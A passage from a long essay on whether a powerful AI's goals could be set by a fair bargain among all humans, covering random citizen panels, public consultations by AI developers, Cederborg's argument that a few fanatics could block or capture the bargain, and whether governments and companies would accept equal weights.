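
The group veto works well with a random sample because it already ignores very small groups. For a list of 100 options, the threshold is 1 per cent, and a sample of 18,400 people gives the size of a group near that threshold to within about 0.15 percentage points.

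The sample can't provide the minimum gain that Nash's rule needs, but a specification could require it for every household. The verifier could then check the requirement in the world model, though this would help Ben's mother only if the model included her ventilator.

### Would a panel choose well for everyone?

So far the sample has only supplied numbers to a solver. The sampled people could also make the decision themselves as a panel, as citizens' assemblies do when they agree on recommendations. *Can a Few Decide for Many?* (Caragiannis, Micha and Peters, 2024) examines how much worse the panel's choice might be than the best choice for the whole population.

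In their model, people and options are points in a space, and an option is worse for a person the farther away it is. The panel picks the option with the smallest total distance to its own members. The researchers then divide that option's total distance to the whole population by the total for the best option. A ratio of 1.1, averaged over all the panels that the lottery might produce, means that the total distance is on average 10 per cent greater than necessary.

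They proved that a random panel of order ε⁻² ln(m/ε) people keeps this average ratio below 1 + ε when there are m options, however large the population. With the constants in their proof, about 17,700 people are enough for 1,000 options and a 10 per cent error. A million options would need only about 26,400 people at the same error, but reducing the error to 1 per cent for 1,000 options would need about two million.

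Those figures are cautious, and much smaller panels may do well in practice. The researchers also tested panels of up to 40 people on survey data from the United States and Austria, and the average ratio fell quickly towards 1 as the panels grew. But they calculated the distances from personal characteristics such as sex and education, and used the survey respondents themselves as the options, so the results are weak evidence about how well a panel would choose between policies for a grid.

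One of their results also bears on Dalrymple's baseline. Any lottery that gives everybody an equal chance of joining the panel has an average ratio of at most 3, even if the panel is a single person, who is then a random dictator. So in this model, a random dictator is a poor way to decide, but not disastrous on average.

The model has limits that matter for a bargain. It adds up people's distances from the chosen option, so it compares one person's loss with another's, which Nash's formula avoids. It also assumes that panel members find the best option for themselves as a group. And it measures success by the total distance, so a panel can score very well while choosing something terrible for Ben. Caragiannis and his co-authors leave open what happens if the aim is to minimise the largest distance for any one person. A small random panel seems unlikely to manage that, because the best option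 can depend on a single person far from everyone else, whom the panel would almost certainly not include.

An unlucky draw could also fill the panel entirely with members of a tiny minority. Caragiannis and colleagues show that a method called Fair Greedy Capture limits how badly such a panel can choose. It groups people with similar views and draws panel members from each group, so that no possible panel of three or more can make a choice more than 127 times as bad as the best one. This limit is loose, and the organiser has to know everybody's views before drawing the panel, which removes much of the saving from sampling.

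Later work extends the theory to decisions with infinitely many possible answers, such as how to divide a repair budget between districts. Brustle, Fioravanti and colleagues (2025), in *The Panel Complexity of Sortition*, show that the panel size needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of projects and again doesn't depend on the population. If the panel's choice is nearly the best for its own members, it is on average nearly the best for everyone, with an extra error of ε.

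Brustle and colleagues prove a similar result for a kind of fairness called the core. A budget is in the core if no group could take its proportional share of the money and spend it in a way that all its members prefer. If the panel's budget is in the core for its own members, it is very probably close to being in the core for the population. Some protection for minorities therefore survives sampling, though a group can be so small that its whole claim falls within the permitted error. For average cost, they also show that no fixed panel size removes the additive error. If only a handful of people bear any cost, for example, a panel that includes none of them will find no cost.

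### Who turns up?

All these results assume that the organiser can draw anyone and that everyone drawn takes part. In practice, according to Flanigan and Volić (2026) in *The New Mathematics of Democracy*, organisers invite a large random sample of residents and hold a second lottery among those who say yes. These volunteers tend to be older and better educated than other people, so the second lottery has quotas for features such as age and education.

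A bigger sample doesn't correct for people who don't volunteer. If 20 per cent of people oppose a policy and are half as likely as everyone else to volunteer, they will make up about 11 per cent of the volunteers, whether there are a thousand volunteers or a billion. Quotas correct this only if opposition correlates with a trait that the organiser thought to include. People who care for a relative at home might be unable to spare 80 hours, and few quotas would cover them.

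Finding people to invite can be difficult too. In Germany and Italy, municipalities keep the population registers. According to *City Sampling for Citizens' Assemblies* (2025), one German municipality has only 9 inhabitants, and many municipalities are reluctant to let organisers sample more than about 10 per cent of their residents. A worldwide lottery would have to work with thousands of such registers and find another method where there are none.

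Even a perfect draw leaves out small groups. Under a common standard of proportional representation, a group is entitled to a seat on a panel of k people only if it makes up at least 1/k of the population. For a worldwide panel of 1,000, that is 8.2 million people. *Temporal Panel Selection in Ongoing Citizens' Assemblies* (Kalaycı and Micha, 2026) studies how a permanent assembly with changing members could represent small groups better. If two groups each make up an eighth of the population and a panel has four seats, neither group is entitled to a seat, but they can take turns holding one.

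Over ten panels of 1,000, the threshold falls to 820,000 people. Kolly and Segerie mention that the AI's top-level policy could expire every week. If each renewal had a new panel, the threshold would fall to about 158,000 within a year. The guarantee is approximate, since a group's representative may be only fairly similar to its members. It also does little for a group first represented on the second panel if the first panel has fixed the policy for thirty years.

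### What real exercises have changed

Citizens' assemblies have influenced important decisions. Flanigan and Volić report well over a thousand assemblies and similar bodies around the world. In Ireland, an assembly made up of a small sample of citizens recommended repealing the constitutional ban on abortion, but the final decision went to the whole electorate, which approved the change in a 2018 referendum.

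The largest regular public consultation on AI is the Global Dialogues, run by the Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that brings public input into AI development. The 2024 call from Dalrymple's programme cited the organisation's earlier assemblies as an example of how to obtain representative input. The organisation's *2025 Global Dialogues Index* reports seven rounds with more than 6,000 people in 70 countries, but its review of the same year, *Democracy and AI*, reports six rounds and more than 10,000 people. Participants answered questions about how they use AI and whom they trust, and 58 per cent trusted AI chatbots more than their elected representatives.

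An eighth round asked 1,041 people in 64 countries how to share the wealth that AI creates. According to the Collective Intelligence Project's *Built on Shared Knowledge*, 52 per cent wanted a small team of experts to run a new global fund, but 69 per cent wanted a large representative council once the fund had reached global scale. Asked how to choose the council's members, 48 per cent put expertise first and 34 per cent preferred elections. These answers give some support to letting a few people represent everyone, at least for managing money.

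The Collective Intelligence Project's exercise is weaker evidence about humanity as a whole. The organisers recruited participants online, though about a quarter of the world's people are offline. Of the participants, 67 per cent were under 35, and 98 per cent came across AI systems at least once a week. The Project describes the exercise as a structured dialogue, not a nationally representative poll.

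The Collective Intelligence Project reports that Meta, Cohere and the British and American AI safety institutes used its findings to test their assumptions and decide what to evaluate. It also reports that its evaluation tools influenced how developers tuned their models, but it does not name any model that changed.

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) shows a clearer path from public input to an AI developer's rules. About 1,000 people in 19 countries each saw 5 to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects and ranked four possible answers to each prompt. OpenAI then had a model rank the same answers according to its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. People agreed with the model's ranking about 80 per cent of the time. Most of the disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of conspiracy theories.

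OpenAI adopted some of the resulting proposals for changing the Model Spec, postponed others and rejected the rest for reasons of principle or feasibility. Since OpenAI uses the document as a framework for training and evaluation, the adopted changes could plausibly affect its models. But the company made the final decision and didn't ask the participants whether its proposals matched what they meant. It also focused on preferences that many participants shared, so an objection like Ben's would probably not have become a proposal.

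OpenAI lists the small number of participants as a limitation, but the way it chose them matters more. A random sample of 1,000 people would usually give an average within about four percentage points of the true one. OpenAI's sample left out everyone who couldn't read English, and about a third of the participants lived in the United States.

Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* was far larger but had the same weakness. In December 2025, an AI interviewer spoke with users of the company's model, Claude, in 159 countries and 70 languages. The Next Web's *The largest AI survey ever reveals what humans actually want* puts the number at 80,508 people in seven days. That speed makes AI interviews with billions of people seem more feasible. But the interviews covered people's hopes and fears rather than choices between policies, and interviewing more Claude users wouldn't show what other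 people think.

These were all consultations, and people may want more from a company than to be consulted. In separate research by Anthropic, only 15 per cent of Americans said they trusted AI companies to decide how AI is developed and used.

### A chance instead of a seat

Supporters of a lottery can argue that it treats people as equals, because everyone has the same chance of being chosen. Panel members can also question experts and change their minds, which matters if most people have no settled view. And they can speak for themselves, so no AI delegate has to guess what they want.

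But with a new panel of 1,000 people every year, someone who lives for 80 years has only about one chance in 100,000 of ever serving. Panel members are unlikely to know about Ben's mother, and Ben can't make them take her into account. A thousand people are also much easier to bribe or threaten than eight billion.

Known risks are easier to deal with. If the grid operator has a list of customers with ventilators, it can interview all of them in addition to the random panel. The danger comes from losses that nobody has thought of, and usually only the people who suffer them can report them.

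An organiser could therefore let a panel choose the policy and then give everyone else time to object. If one person in a million stood to lose, about 8,200 people worldwide would have grounds to come forward, and nobody would need to interview the rest. This would restore much of the protection that sampling removes, if people heard about the policy in time and understood what it would do to them. People could still falsely claim that they would lose.

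## Could a few extremists block or capture the bargain?

People who are honest about their losses could also block an agreement, because some would count a policy as a loss if it treats their neighbours too well, and giving everyone a seat includes them. In April 2024 Thomas Cederborg, who studies which goals would be safe to give a powerful AI, argued in the comments on *A list of core AI safety problems and how I hope to solve them* that under Dalrymple's random dictator baseline, a tiny number of such fanatics could dominate a negotiation among billions.

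### A parliament of everyone

Cederborg first found the problem in a different proposal, coherent extrapolated volition (CEV). Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) describes a superintelligence that would do what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be. It would act only where those improved wishes agree.

A later page by Yudkowsky, *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, points to a method for handling disagreement that the philosopher Nick Bostrom sketched in 2009. Bostrom's method was meant for one person who is unsure which moral theory is right. Each theory gets delegates in an imaginary parliament, in proportion to how likely the person thinks it is to be right, and the delegates bargain and vote. To stop a bare majority from ignoring everyone else, the delegates bargain as if a lottery would settle the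 vote, with each option's chance equal to its share of the votes, though the option with the most votes actually wins. *The parliamentary approach to moral uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) develops a formal version.

If the delegates represent people instead of moral theories, each one bargains as if their person had a small chance of deciding everything, which is the random dictator baseline Dalrymple chose. Cederborg points out in *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* (2025) that replacing theories with people matters because a moral theory rarely demands that another theory suffer, whereas some people want other people to suffer.

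### How a threat captures the bargain

Yudkowsky accepted the criticism in a note he added to the CEV page in 2023. In his example, 1 per cent of people genuinely want to create hell for everyone but themselves, and hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. The extremists' utilities in this table are illustrative.

| Outcome | Each ordinary person (99%) | Each extremist (1%) |
|---|---|---|
| No superintelligence | 0 | 0 |
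| Heaven for everyone | 1 | 0 |
| Extremists rule but harm nobody | 0 | 0.5 |
| Hell for everyone else | −100 | 1 |
| Baseline: random dictator | −0.01 | 0.01 |

An ordinary person has a 99 per cent chance of heaven, worth 1, and a 1 per cent chance of hell, worth −100. The expected value is 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01. Because 0 is better than −0.01, ordinary people would accept a deal in which the extremists rule and everyone else gets nothing. Yudkowsky concludes that the extremists "can steal the entire future", and agrees with Cederborg that nobody should use this baseline.

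A solver wouldn't necessarily choose the worst deal that people would accept. Nash's product multiplies everyone's gains together, and 99 in every 100 of those gains belong to ordinary people. With the numbers in the table, the Nash solution is a lottery with a 97 per cent chance of heaven and a 3 per cent chance that the extremists rule. That 3 per cent is three times the extremists' share of the population, which is unfair but far from giving them everything.

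The result is much worse if the extremists care about little except punishment. If ruling were worth only 0.02 to them, the solver would have to give them slightly more than a 50 per cent chance of ruling, because they would prefer their 1 per cent chance of creating hell to anything less.

The bargain also gets worse for ordinary people as hell gets worse. *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* (Cederborg, 2023) describes fanatics who want the maximum punishment for all heretics but would settle for a high chance of a lesser one. Suppose that, to an ordinary person, heaven is worth 1, the lesser punishment −50 and hell −1,000,000, and that ruling is worth nothing to the fanatics. An ordinary person's baseline is then about −9,999, so heaven is a gain of about 10,000 and the lesser punishment is a gain of about 9,949. If the lesser punishment is worth 0.5 to each fanatic,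 the Nash solution is to inflict it on everyone else with certainty. The loss of heaven counts as a small concession because the formula measures gains from such a low baseline.

The number of fanatics needed to cancel the whole gain depends on how bad the worst outcome can get. One person in 100 million could do it only if everyone else would give up heaven to avoid a one-in-100-million risk of hell. Cederborg assumes that an AI could always devise something far worse than the lesser punishment. That may be true, but as punishments get worse, people's utilities need not keep falling at the same rate.

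### Dalrymple's reply

Dalrymple replied that the dictator could choose only among Pareto improvements on a world with no superintelligence. Hurting heretics would make them worse off than they would be in that world, so the dictator couldn't choose to hurt them.

This works well with the numbers in the first table. An extremist who won the draw could at most choose to rule without harming anyone, which leaves ordinary people at 0. Ordinary people's baseline therefore rises from −0.01 to 0.99, and the extremists gain nothing from wanting hell.

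This protection doesn't fully cover lotteries. A 99.5 per cent chance of heaven with a 0.5 per cent chance of hell is worth 0.495 on average to an ordinary person, which is still better than no superintelligence. To rule out hell, the solver would have to compare every possible outcome of a lottery with the baseline, not just the average. Ben would also benefit, because the lotteries that sometimes cut off his district first would fail this stricter test.

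### Two people who leave nothing to agree on

Cederborg agreed that Dalrymple's proposal differed in important ways from the parliamentary version of CEV. But he argued that if hurting heretics is ruled out, every other option is too. He imagined two people, Gregg and Jeff, who each believe that a powerful AI has a moral duty to punish heretics. Each would rather have no superintelligence than one that neglects this duty. They define heretics differently, and everyone alive is a heretic to at least one of them.

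Suppose Gregg considers Ana and Jeff heretics, and Jeff considers Ben and Gregg heretics. These utilities are again illustrative.

| Outcome | Ana | Ben | Gregg | Jeff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No superintelligence | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| AI helps everyone and punishes nobody | 5 | 5 | −1 | −1 |
| AI punishes only Gregg's heretics | −50 | 5 | 5 | −50 |
| AI punishes only Jeff's heretics | 5 | −50 | −50 | 5 |
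| AI punishes both groups | −50 | −50 | −50 | −50 |

Every outcome with an AI puts somebody below 0. A lottery over these outcomes doesn't help, because Gregg's and Jeff's utilities add up to less than 0 in each one, so no mixture can bring both men up to 0. Only having no superintelligence passes the Pareto test, and Ana and Ben each lose 5 as a result.

Gregg can block the agreement without making a threat, and his objection can be mild, since a loss of 1 blocks it as firmly as a loss of 1,000. In a later discussion, Cederborg said that even Jeff is unnecessary, because one person who insists on a punishment is enough if the person he wants to punish refuses it. Cederborg concludes in *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* that for a large group, nothing a powerful AI could do, including doing nothing, would be a Pareto improvement.

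Extremists like Gregg could be very rare and still threaten the bargain, because the population is so large. If each person has only a one-in-a-billion chance of being like Gregg, there is a 99.7 per cent chance that at least two such people are alive today.

### Ignoring preferences about other people

The simplest remedy is to leave Gregg's wishes about heretics out of the calculation. The economist John Harsanyi argued that a moral calculation should exclude antisocial preferences such as sadism, envy and malice. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin made a broader distinction between personal preferences, about what a person gets, and external preferences, about what other people get. He argued that counting external preferences lets some people's opinions of others affect how much those others receive.

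If the solver ignored Gregg's and Jeff's views on heretics, it would count only the helpful AI's effect on their own lives. The AI improves their lives too, so that policy would pass the Pareto test.

In 1970 the economist Amartya Sen showed that keeping such preferences can also have a drawback. In his example, two men have one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. The first, a prude, would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let the second man enjoy it. The second would most like the prude to read it, but would rather read it himself than have nobody read it.

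Suppose each man has the right to decide whether he himself reads the book. The second man would rather read it than have nobody read it, so his right ranks that outcome higher, while the prude's right ranks nobody reading it above the prude reading it. But both men would rather the prude read it than the second man, so the Pareto test ranks the prude reading it above the second man reading it. Each of the three outcomes is therefore worse than another, and there is no best choice. If the solver ignores what each man wants the other to read, the problem disappears and the second man reads the book.

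However, excluding preferences about other people, as Dworkin suggests, would remove too much from a bargain. Ben's main concern about power cuts is his mother's ventilator, and that concern would be excluded. His mother has her own seat, but if she can't speak for herself, her protection may depend on what Ben says.

Harsanyi's narrower rule would still count Ben's concern, but somebody has to decide which preferences are antisocial. A wish to keep a murderer in prison could come from malice, a sense of justice or fear of another murder. Whoever classifies such wishes decides, before the bargaining starts, which parts of people's preferences count.

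Gregg could also describe his objection as a preference about AI. In the discussion of Cederborg's 2025 post, the fanatic mainly objects to letting an unethical AI determine the fate of the world, and many people who hate nobody share that objection. To exclude it, the solver would have to examine why Gregg considers the AI unethical and reject his reason.

In 2004, Yudkowsky considered and rejected a similar filter, which would have extrapolated people's compassion but not their hatred. He objected that people themselves judge compassion to be better than hatred, so the extrapolation should already include that judgement. He gave the example of Fred, who wants to kill Steve out of hatred but believes that hatred is never a good reason to kill. Fred would be horrified by the idea if he hated less, so Yudkowsky wouldn't count the killing as something Fred really wants.

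Yudkowsky also refused to write a list of inalienable rights into the starting design, because he expected to get at least three out of ten wrong. He would allow at most a "Last Judge", who could look at the predicted outcome and switch the AI off but could not change its goals. This approach avoids a central list of banned preferences, but it gives only one person a veto. It also depends on hatred fading with reflection, and he admitted he wasn't sure it would.

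Blocking was partly deliberate in his design. He thought it should take less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about, and that a strong, clear preference held by 10 per cent of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60 per cent. But only the Last Judge could stop everything alone, whereas under the Pareto test anyone can.

### Letting people control preferences about themselves

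Cederborg's own solution, in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, would give people much of the say over which preferences about them count. The AI would count a preference about someone only if it expresses concern for that person's well-being or if that person approves of counting it.

This removes the threat of hell from the parliament, because ordinary people wouldn't approve of counting a wish to torture them. Cederborg says it would also solve the blocking problem in Dalrymple's proposal. It keeps Ben's concern for his mother without needing her permission, which is an advantage over Dworkin's line. No official has to judge whether a hostile wish is justified, since the target can refuse it.

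An official would still have to interpret the rule's terms. An inquisitor may sincerely believe that burning Steve's body will save his soul, and would call this concern for Steve's well-being. The word "about" is also hard to define. If Ana wants power on winter evenings and the grid can supply only one district, her wish affects Ben as much as her. If it counts as a preference about Ben, he can cancel it, and Ana can cancel his. But if only explicit mentions of Ben count, Ana's delegate could harm him with a policy that cuts off his district without naming it.

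The rule might also protect dangerous people. A violent man would not approve of counting his neighbours' wish to see him locked up. The neighbours could instead state a preference for their own safety, which would cover most cases but would not fully satisfy a victim who wants justice for a past crime.

Cederborg acknowledges that his general principle is underspecified and that people would have to settle many borderline cases arbitrarily. He calls it necessary but not sufficient for safety. The principle would still leave much less to central judgement than a list of antisocial preferences would, so it seems the better filter.

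### Fallbacks that don't reward threats

Another approach leaves preferences alone and changes what happens if talks fail. In *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??*, Diffractor explains how some standard bargaining rules reward people for inventing ways to hurt one another. Under one such rule, the CoCo value, each side's fallback is whatever maximises its own payoff minus the other side's. Suppose one side acquires a weapon it has no wish to use, and the other would pay $1,000 to avoid being attacked with it. The rule then gives the weapon's owner an extra $500, even though nobody fires it.

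Diffractor suggests using fallbacks that each side would want to carry out. Neither side must be able to do better by changing only its own plan. If a power company threatened to black out a city but would lose money by doing so, the blackout would not be part of its fallback, and the company couldn't use it to extract concessions.

This is a good defence against bluffing, but Yudkowsky's extremists really would want to create hell if they controlled a superintelligence. Dalrymple's baseline deals with them better because nobody in it has a superintelligence to misuse.

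Diffractor describes the proposal as an attempt to answer an open question. Many fallbacks usually meet the condition, and the parties may disagree about which to use. It is also unclear how to apply the idea to more than two parties, because what a group can secure alone depends on whether everyone else cooperates, fights or splits up. With eight billion parties, that would be very hard to work out.

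A realistic fallback might still weaken Gregg's veto. If talks collapse, a rival developer could build a superintelligence anyway. That AI would spare heretics whatever Gregg did, so an agreement might leave him no worse off. But a realistic fallback would also favour the leading developers over everyone else, because whoever is closest to building a superintelligence has the least to fear from failed talks.

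### Allowing some people to lose

Since Dalrymple asked only for plans "as close as possible" to fair Pareto improvements, the solver could permit small losses. In the second table, Gregg's utilities run from −50 to 5, so his loss of 1 is just under 2 per cent of his range. A rule that let anyone lose up to 2 per cent would permit the helpful AI.

The same rule would also weaken everyone else's protection. For Ben's mother, losing 2 per cent of her range could mean an extra 2 per cent chance of dying. And the rule wouldn't stop someone who felt more strongly than Gregg, since that person might see an AI that spares heretics as nearly the worst thing imaginable.

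The solver could instead ignore objectors up to a fixed share of the population. If it allowed one person in 10,000 to lose, that would be 820,000 people worldwide, or 1,000 on a grid that serves ten million. Two fanatics could no longer block anything, but neither could the ten ventilator users from the earlier example, whom a sample would miss. A count of objectors doesn't distinguish a person who might die from one who hates the neighbours. Somebody would have to judge their reasons, which brings back the problem of who decides.

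Leaving people out of the Pareto test can also let those who remain in it agree to harm them. Cederborg imagines a test that covers only two people, one who thinks half of humanity are heretics and an altruist who cares about the average quality of life. Both would agree to an AI that makes the heretics' lives much worse, as long as it improves other people's lives by more.

Under Dong and colleagues' group veto, a handful of fanatics are far too few to block anything, whatever their reasons. This applies to Gregg and Jeff, but also to Ben. A group of 12 per cent who ranked a hundred options in the same order could block at most the eleven they liked least, and only those they all found unacceptable.

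Abandoning vetoes altogether creates other dangers. *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* describes an AI that always adopts any option that would beat every other option in a head-to-head vote. If 51 per cent of people agreed on everything and slightly preferred to see the rest suffer, the AI would make the other 49 per cent suffer as much as possible. In ordinary politics, such a majority would have to consider the risk of civil war, but a sufficiently powerful AI might remove that risk.

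Adding up utilities can give one person control. The same post examines a rule that rescales everyone's utilities to have the same variance, a measure of how spread out they are, before adding them up. Suppose one man values a single option and considers the rest equally worthless. With m options, rescaling makes his favourite worth about √m more to him than any other option. For an ordinary person whose utilities are evenly spread, the gap between the best and worst options is only about 3.5. Once there are more than about 8 × 10²⁰ options, the man outvotes 8.2 billion such people, even if his favourite is the worst option for all of them. A design with only 70 on-off settings has more possible versions than that.

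### Paying the objectors

If Gregg dislikes a policy only a little, the solver could offer him something in return. A reader of Cederborg's 2025 post gave an example with nine heretics, one fanatic and a machine that can make twenty cakes. The fanatic minds each cake a heretic receives as much as he enjoys a cake of his own. If the heretics get one each and he gets eleven, he gains 11 − 9 = 2 and each heretic gains 1. Everyone is better off, so a Pareto improvement exists, but the fanatic gets more than half of the cakes because he resents the heretics getting any.

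A second fanatic can make this impossible. Suppose two fanatics also consider each other heretics, and each minds other people's cakes as much as he enjoys his own. Every cake that compensates one of them then hurts the other just as much. If everyone else receives nine cakes in total, the two fanatics' net gains always add up to −18, so at least one of them must lose, no matter how many extra cakes the machine makes for them.

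Compensation is more likely to work when resentment is weaker. If a thousand fanatics all resented one another, it could still work as long as each minded another person's cake less than about a thousandth as much as he enjoyed his own. That could describe many people who disapprove of their neighbours but would still accept a much better life for themselves.

Payment avoids having to disqualify anyone's preferences, but it rewards people for claiming to hate heretics, even if they don't care about them. The solver would either pay for false claims or need an investigator to judge who was sincere. Payment also fails if, as Cederborg supposes, no payment would make Gregg tolerate such an AI.

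### How many people would refuse?

Wanting to punish others severely is not rare. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* reports a survey of 1,084 people in which 11 to 14 per cent of those in the United States, Britain and Pakistan agreed that if hell didn't exist, we should create it to punish evil people. If that share held worldwide, about a billion people would agree.

People can agree with a survey statement without giving anything up, though, and this one is about evil people, not heretics. Someone who agrees may be thinking of a few mass murderers, and might still accept a cure for a child's illness from an AI that won't torture anyone. The survey is good evidence that many people hold strongly punitive views, but weak evidence that many would refuse every possible deal. However, very few people are needed to block a bargain. If one in a million of those billion people would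 really refuse, that would be about a thousand people.

Fanatics may be flexible, since they already trade with people they consider heretics and live in a world where most heretics go unpunished. The reader with the cake example took this as a sign that the gains from a deal would usually outweigh the hatred. Cederborg replied that trading with a heretic is different from accepting an unethical ruler of the world, and that many people care strongly about who holds power. The reader still put the chance that such people would leave no Pareto improvements at about 20 per cent. That figure is a guess, but it is high for a failure that would stop the whole bargain.

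Abundance might not change such people's minds. Althaus argues that once everyone has plenty, people may disagree less about practical matters such as jobs and more about basic values, on which fanatics may refuse to trade or compromise. Gregg could have everything he wants for himself and still object to how Ben lives.

Reflection might help with beliefs that rest on factual mistakes. A person who wants hell to exist only because of a religious text might stop wanting it after learning that the text was wrong. But religion doesn't seem to be the only source of such views. Most people in China are atheists or agnostics, yet about 16 to 19 per cent of Chinese respondents in the fanaticism survey consistently endorsed extreme and eternal punishment, compared with about 10 to 14 per cent of Americans.

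A more useful survey would describe a specific benefit, such as reliable electricity or a cure for cancer, and ask people whether they would give it up to stop an AI from also helping the people they most despise. It could then increase the benefit until they accepted it. With eight billion seats, the most important result is how many people would refuse however large the benefit, and even a survey of a million people could easily miss all of them.

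## Would governments and companies accept an equal say for everyone?

A bargain among eight billion people could happen only if the governments and companies that lead in AI first agreed to give up most of their influence over the technology. Critics think it is naive to expect that.

In November 2025, Oliver Habryka argued this point at length with a commenter who doubted that equal weights would ever come about. Habryka runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind the forum LessWrong, where the two were commenting on *Moral Alignment*, a post proposing that AI should benefit all sentient beings and not only humans. They were discussing Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, but their arguments apply to any bargain over a powerful AI.

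### The case for one vote each

The argument began when a reader complained that it was unjust for only humans to be a source of the AI's values. Habryka replied that this confused morality with game theory. In his view, people get a share in the bargain because others need their cooperation to get the AI built. Nobody needs animals' cooperation, though people who care about animals can use some of their own share to protect them.

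The sceptic argued that if people get a seat in the bargaining because they have power, their power will probably also determine how much they gain from it. Heads of state and employees of AI companies would then have far more influence than anyone else.

Habryka answered that "all of humanity equally" is the best available Schelling point. A Schelling point is an option that people can settle on without discussion because it stands out. For example, two strangers who have to meet in Paris might both go to the Eiffel Tower. No set of unequal weights stands out in this way. If engineers get double weight, they can ask for triple, and soldiers can ask for double too.

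He did not insist on exact equality, because he thought any reasonable division would be far better than a fight for control of the world. But he feared that complicated terms would leave people fighting over which terms to adopt, each racing to build the most powerful AI first. "Each alive human one vote" seemed to him the most natural rule, though he was open to a better one.

He also argued that simple rules are easier to audit. The parties would have to check the instructions given to the AI, and it is much easier for an inspector to confirm that everyone has the same weight than that two hundred negotiated weights are correct.

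*In favour of a selective CEV initial dynamic* argues for starting with the minds of only some people, yet grants that all humankind is clearly a Schelling point. Coming from an opponent of including everyone, this is decent evidence that the option stands out, but little evidence that powerful people would choose it, because other options stand out too. One vote for each state is just as simple, and so is an even split between the two strongest states.

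Another commenter defended equal weights as a rallying point for people without power. If vegans will join only if animals get votes, and others insist on votes for future people or God, the coalition never forms and the powerful do as they like. Simplicity helps the weak more than the strong, because billions of people can't work out complicated terms the way a few leaders in a room can.

### The case for a deal among a few

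The sceptic knew of no bargaining problem that people had solved by weighting everyone in the world equally, and said that most democracies don't even weight their own citizens equally. In the United States Senate, for example, Wyoming, with fewer than 600,000 people, has the same two seats as California, with about 39 million. In the International Monetary Fund, the United States has about 16 per cent of the votes with about 4 per cent of the world's people. The Fund's biggest decisions need 85 per cent of the votes, so the United States can block them alone.

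The sceptic expected that, even if humans kept control of AI, a small number of powerful people, some representing nations, would negotiate an ad hoc division. The sceptic called equal weighting "so implausible that it seems pointless to even discuss it" as a practical solution, and guessed that neither of them would hear about the talks until they were over.

Habryka found that forecast implausible as well. He doubted that leaders could arrange a very unequal deal without other people panicking and starting to race, and he expected most such attempts to end without a good agreement. The disagreement therefore depends on what excluded people could do about such a deal. Most governments can't build the most advanced AI, so they couldn't start a race. A nuclear-armed state could threaten to disrupt someone else's project, which might win its government a seat in the bargaining, but wouldn't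 give one to each of its citizens.

He also pointed out that direct democracies exist and that "one person one vote" is already close to how humanity governs itself, so applying it to AI would be a relatively small step. The step looks larger to a leading state. Its citizens may have equal votes in choosing who runs a government they already share, but a worldwide vote would give foreigners most of the control over the country's most valuable technology.

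One commenter in the thread also objected that liberal governments shared power largely out of self-interest, because free and educated workers made their countries richer. The commenter cited China. American politicians argued around 2000 that trade would make the country both rich and democratic, but it grew rich without becoming democratic, and its government used the new technology for surveillance. This one case refutes the idea that prosperity always leads governments to share power, though it can't establish a general rule.

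AI could weaken the old incentive further. Governments still need people as workers and soldiers, so ordinary people can put pressure on them by refusing to work or fight. If AI systems come to do most of that work, a strike by Ben and his neighbours will do the grid operator little harm. An agreement on equal seats would therefore have a better chance before that happens.

Someone else in the thread pointed out that no country holds referendums on whether to launch nuclear weapons. Someone replied that a launch decision may have to be made within minutes, whereas people could choose an AI's values slowly. That is a fair distinction, but governments have had decades to settle their nuclear strategies and haven't put those to a referendum either.

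Companies have less room to be generous than governments do. A developer that built its AI to serve all of humanity equally would gain no advantage over its competitors, and its shareholders could reasonably question why they had funded it. A law that bound every developer would put those competitors in the same position, so companies might accept equal seats if governments required them.

*Maximum Entropy Morality Metaplastic Constitutionalism And The Dynamic Virtues* (2026) makes a forecast like the sceptic's, based on how developers design AI. If an AI does whatever its operators ask, within limits such as the law, somebody must have the final say over what it does. The essay predicts that this would realistically lock in the power of either a small elite at the AI companies or a clique in government. It concedes that some of these people are altruistic, but argues that reaching such a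 position selects for ambition and the pursuit of power.

Habryka hoped that partly empowered AI systems might mediate between the parties, and he thought they would favour very simple rules. He expected Anthropic's model Claude to choose instructions that served everyone, though he admitted that its present personality is weak evidence about later models. But an AI designed to obey would recommend whatever suited the people giving it orders.

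### Dalrymple's coalition

In 2023, Kolly and Segerie weren't sure how anyone would organise the bargain, given how many questions about the stakeholders were unsettled. Reviewers of their post later questioned whether the plan was politically feasible and judged international coordination a larger bottleneck than expected.

Dalrymple argued in his annex to their post that self-interest would lead leaders to join a visibly fair coalition rather than race, if they feared that even the winner could suffer a catastrophe.

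In his 2024 thesis for ARIA, he hoped to turn the race into a stag hunt, where the only reason to race is fear that the other player will. Cooperation is harder in two other games. In a deadlock, both players would rather race each other than both take the safe route. In a prisoner's dilemma, both prefer mutual safety to a mutual race, but each does better still by racing while the other holds back.

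A simplified version with illustrative numbers shows what changes the game the players are in. Winning the race is worth 100 and losing is worth nothing. Two racers have equal chances of winning, and a player who races alone is sure to win. A race may also end in a catastrophe that leaves both with nothing. If both take the slower, safe route, each gets 40.

| Chance that a race ends in catastrophe | Both safe | Racing alone | Both race | Game |
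|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40 | 90 | 45 | Deadlock |
| 40% | 40 | 60 | 30 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 70% | 40 | 30 | 15 | Stag hunt |

The safe route is the same in every row, so the players cooperate more readily only because they think racing is more dangerous. Better evidence of danger can therefore partly substitute for diplomacy, provided both sides believe it.

Improving the safe route has a similar effect. At a 40 per cent risk, raising the route's value from 40 to 70 turns the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, because 70 is more than the 60 from racing alone. Dalrymple's conditions on how long the safe route takes and how much it yields along the way are meant to make it valuable enough.

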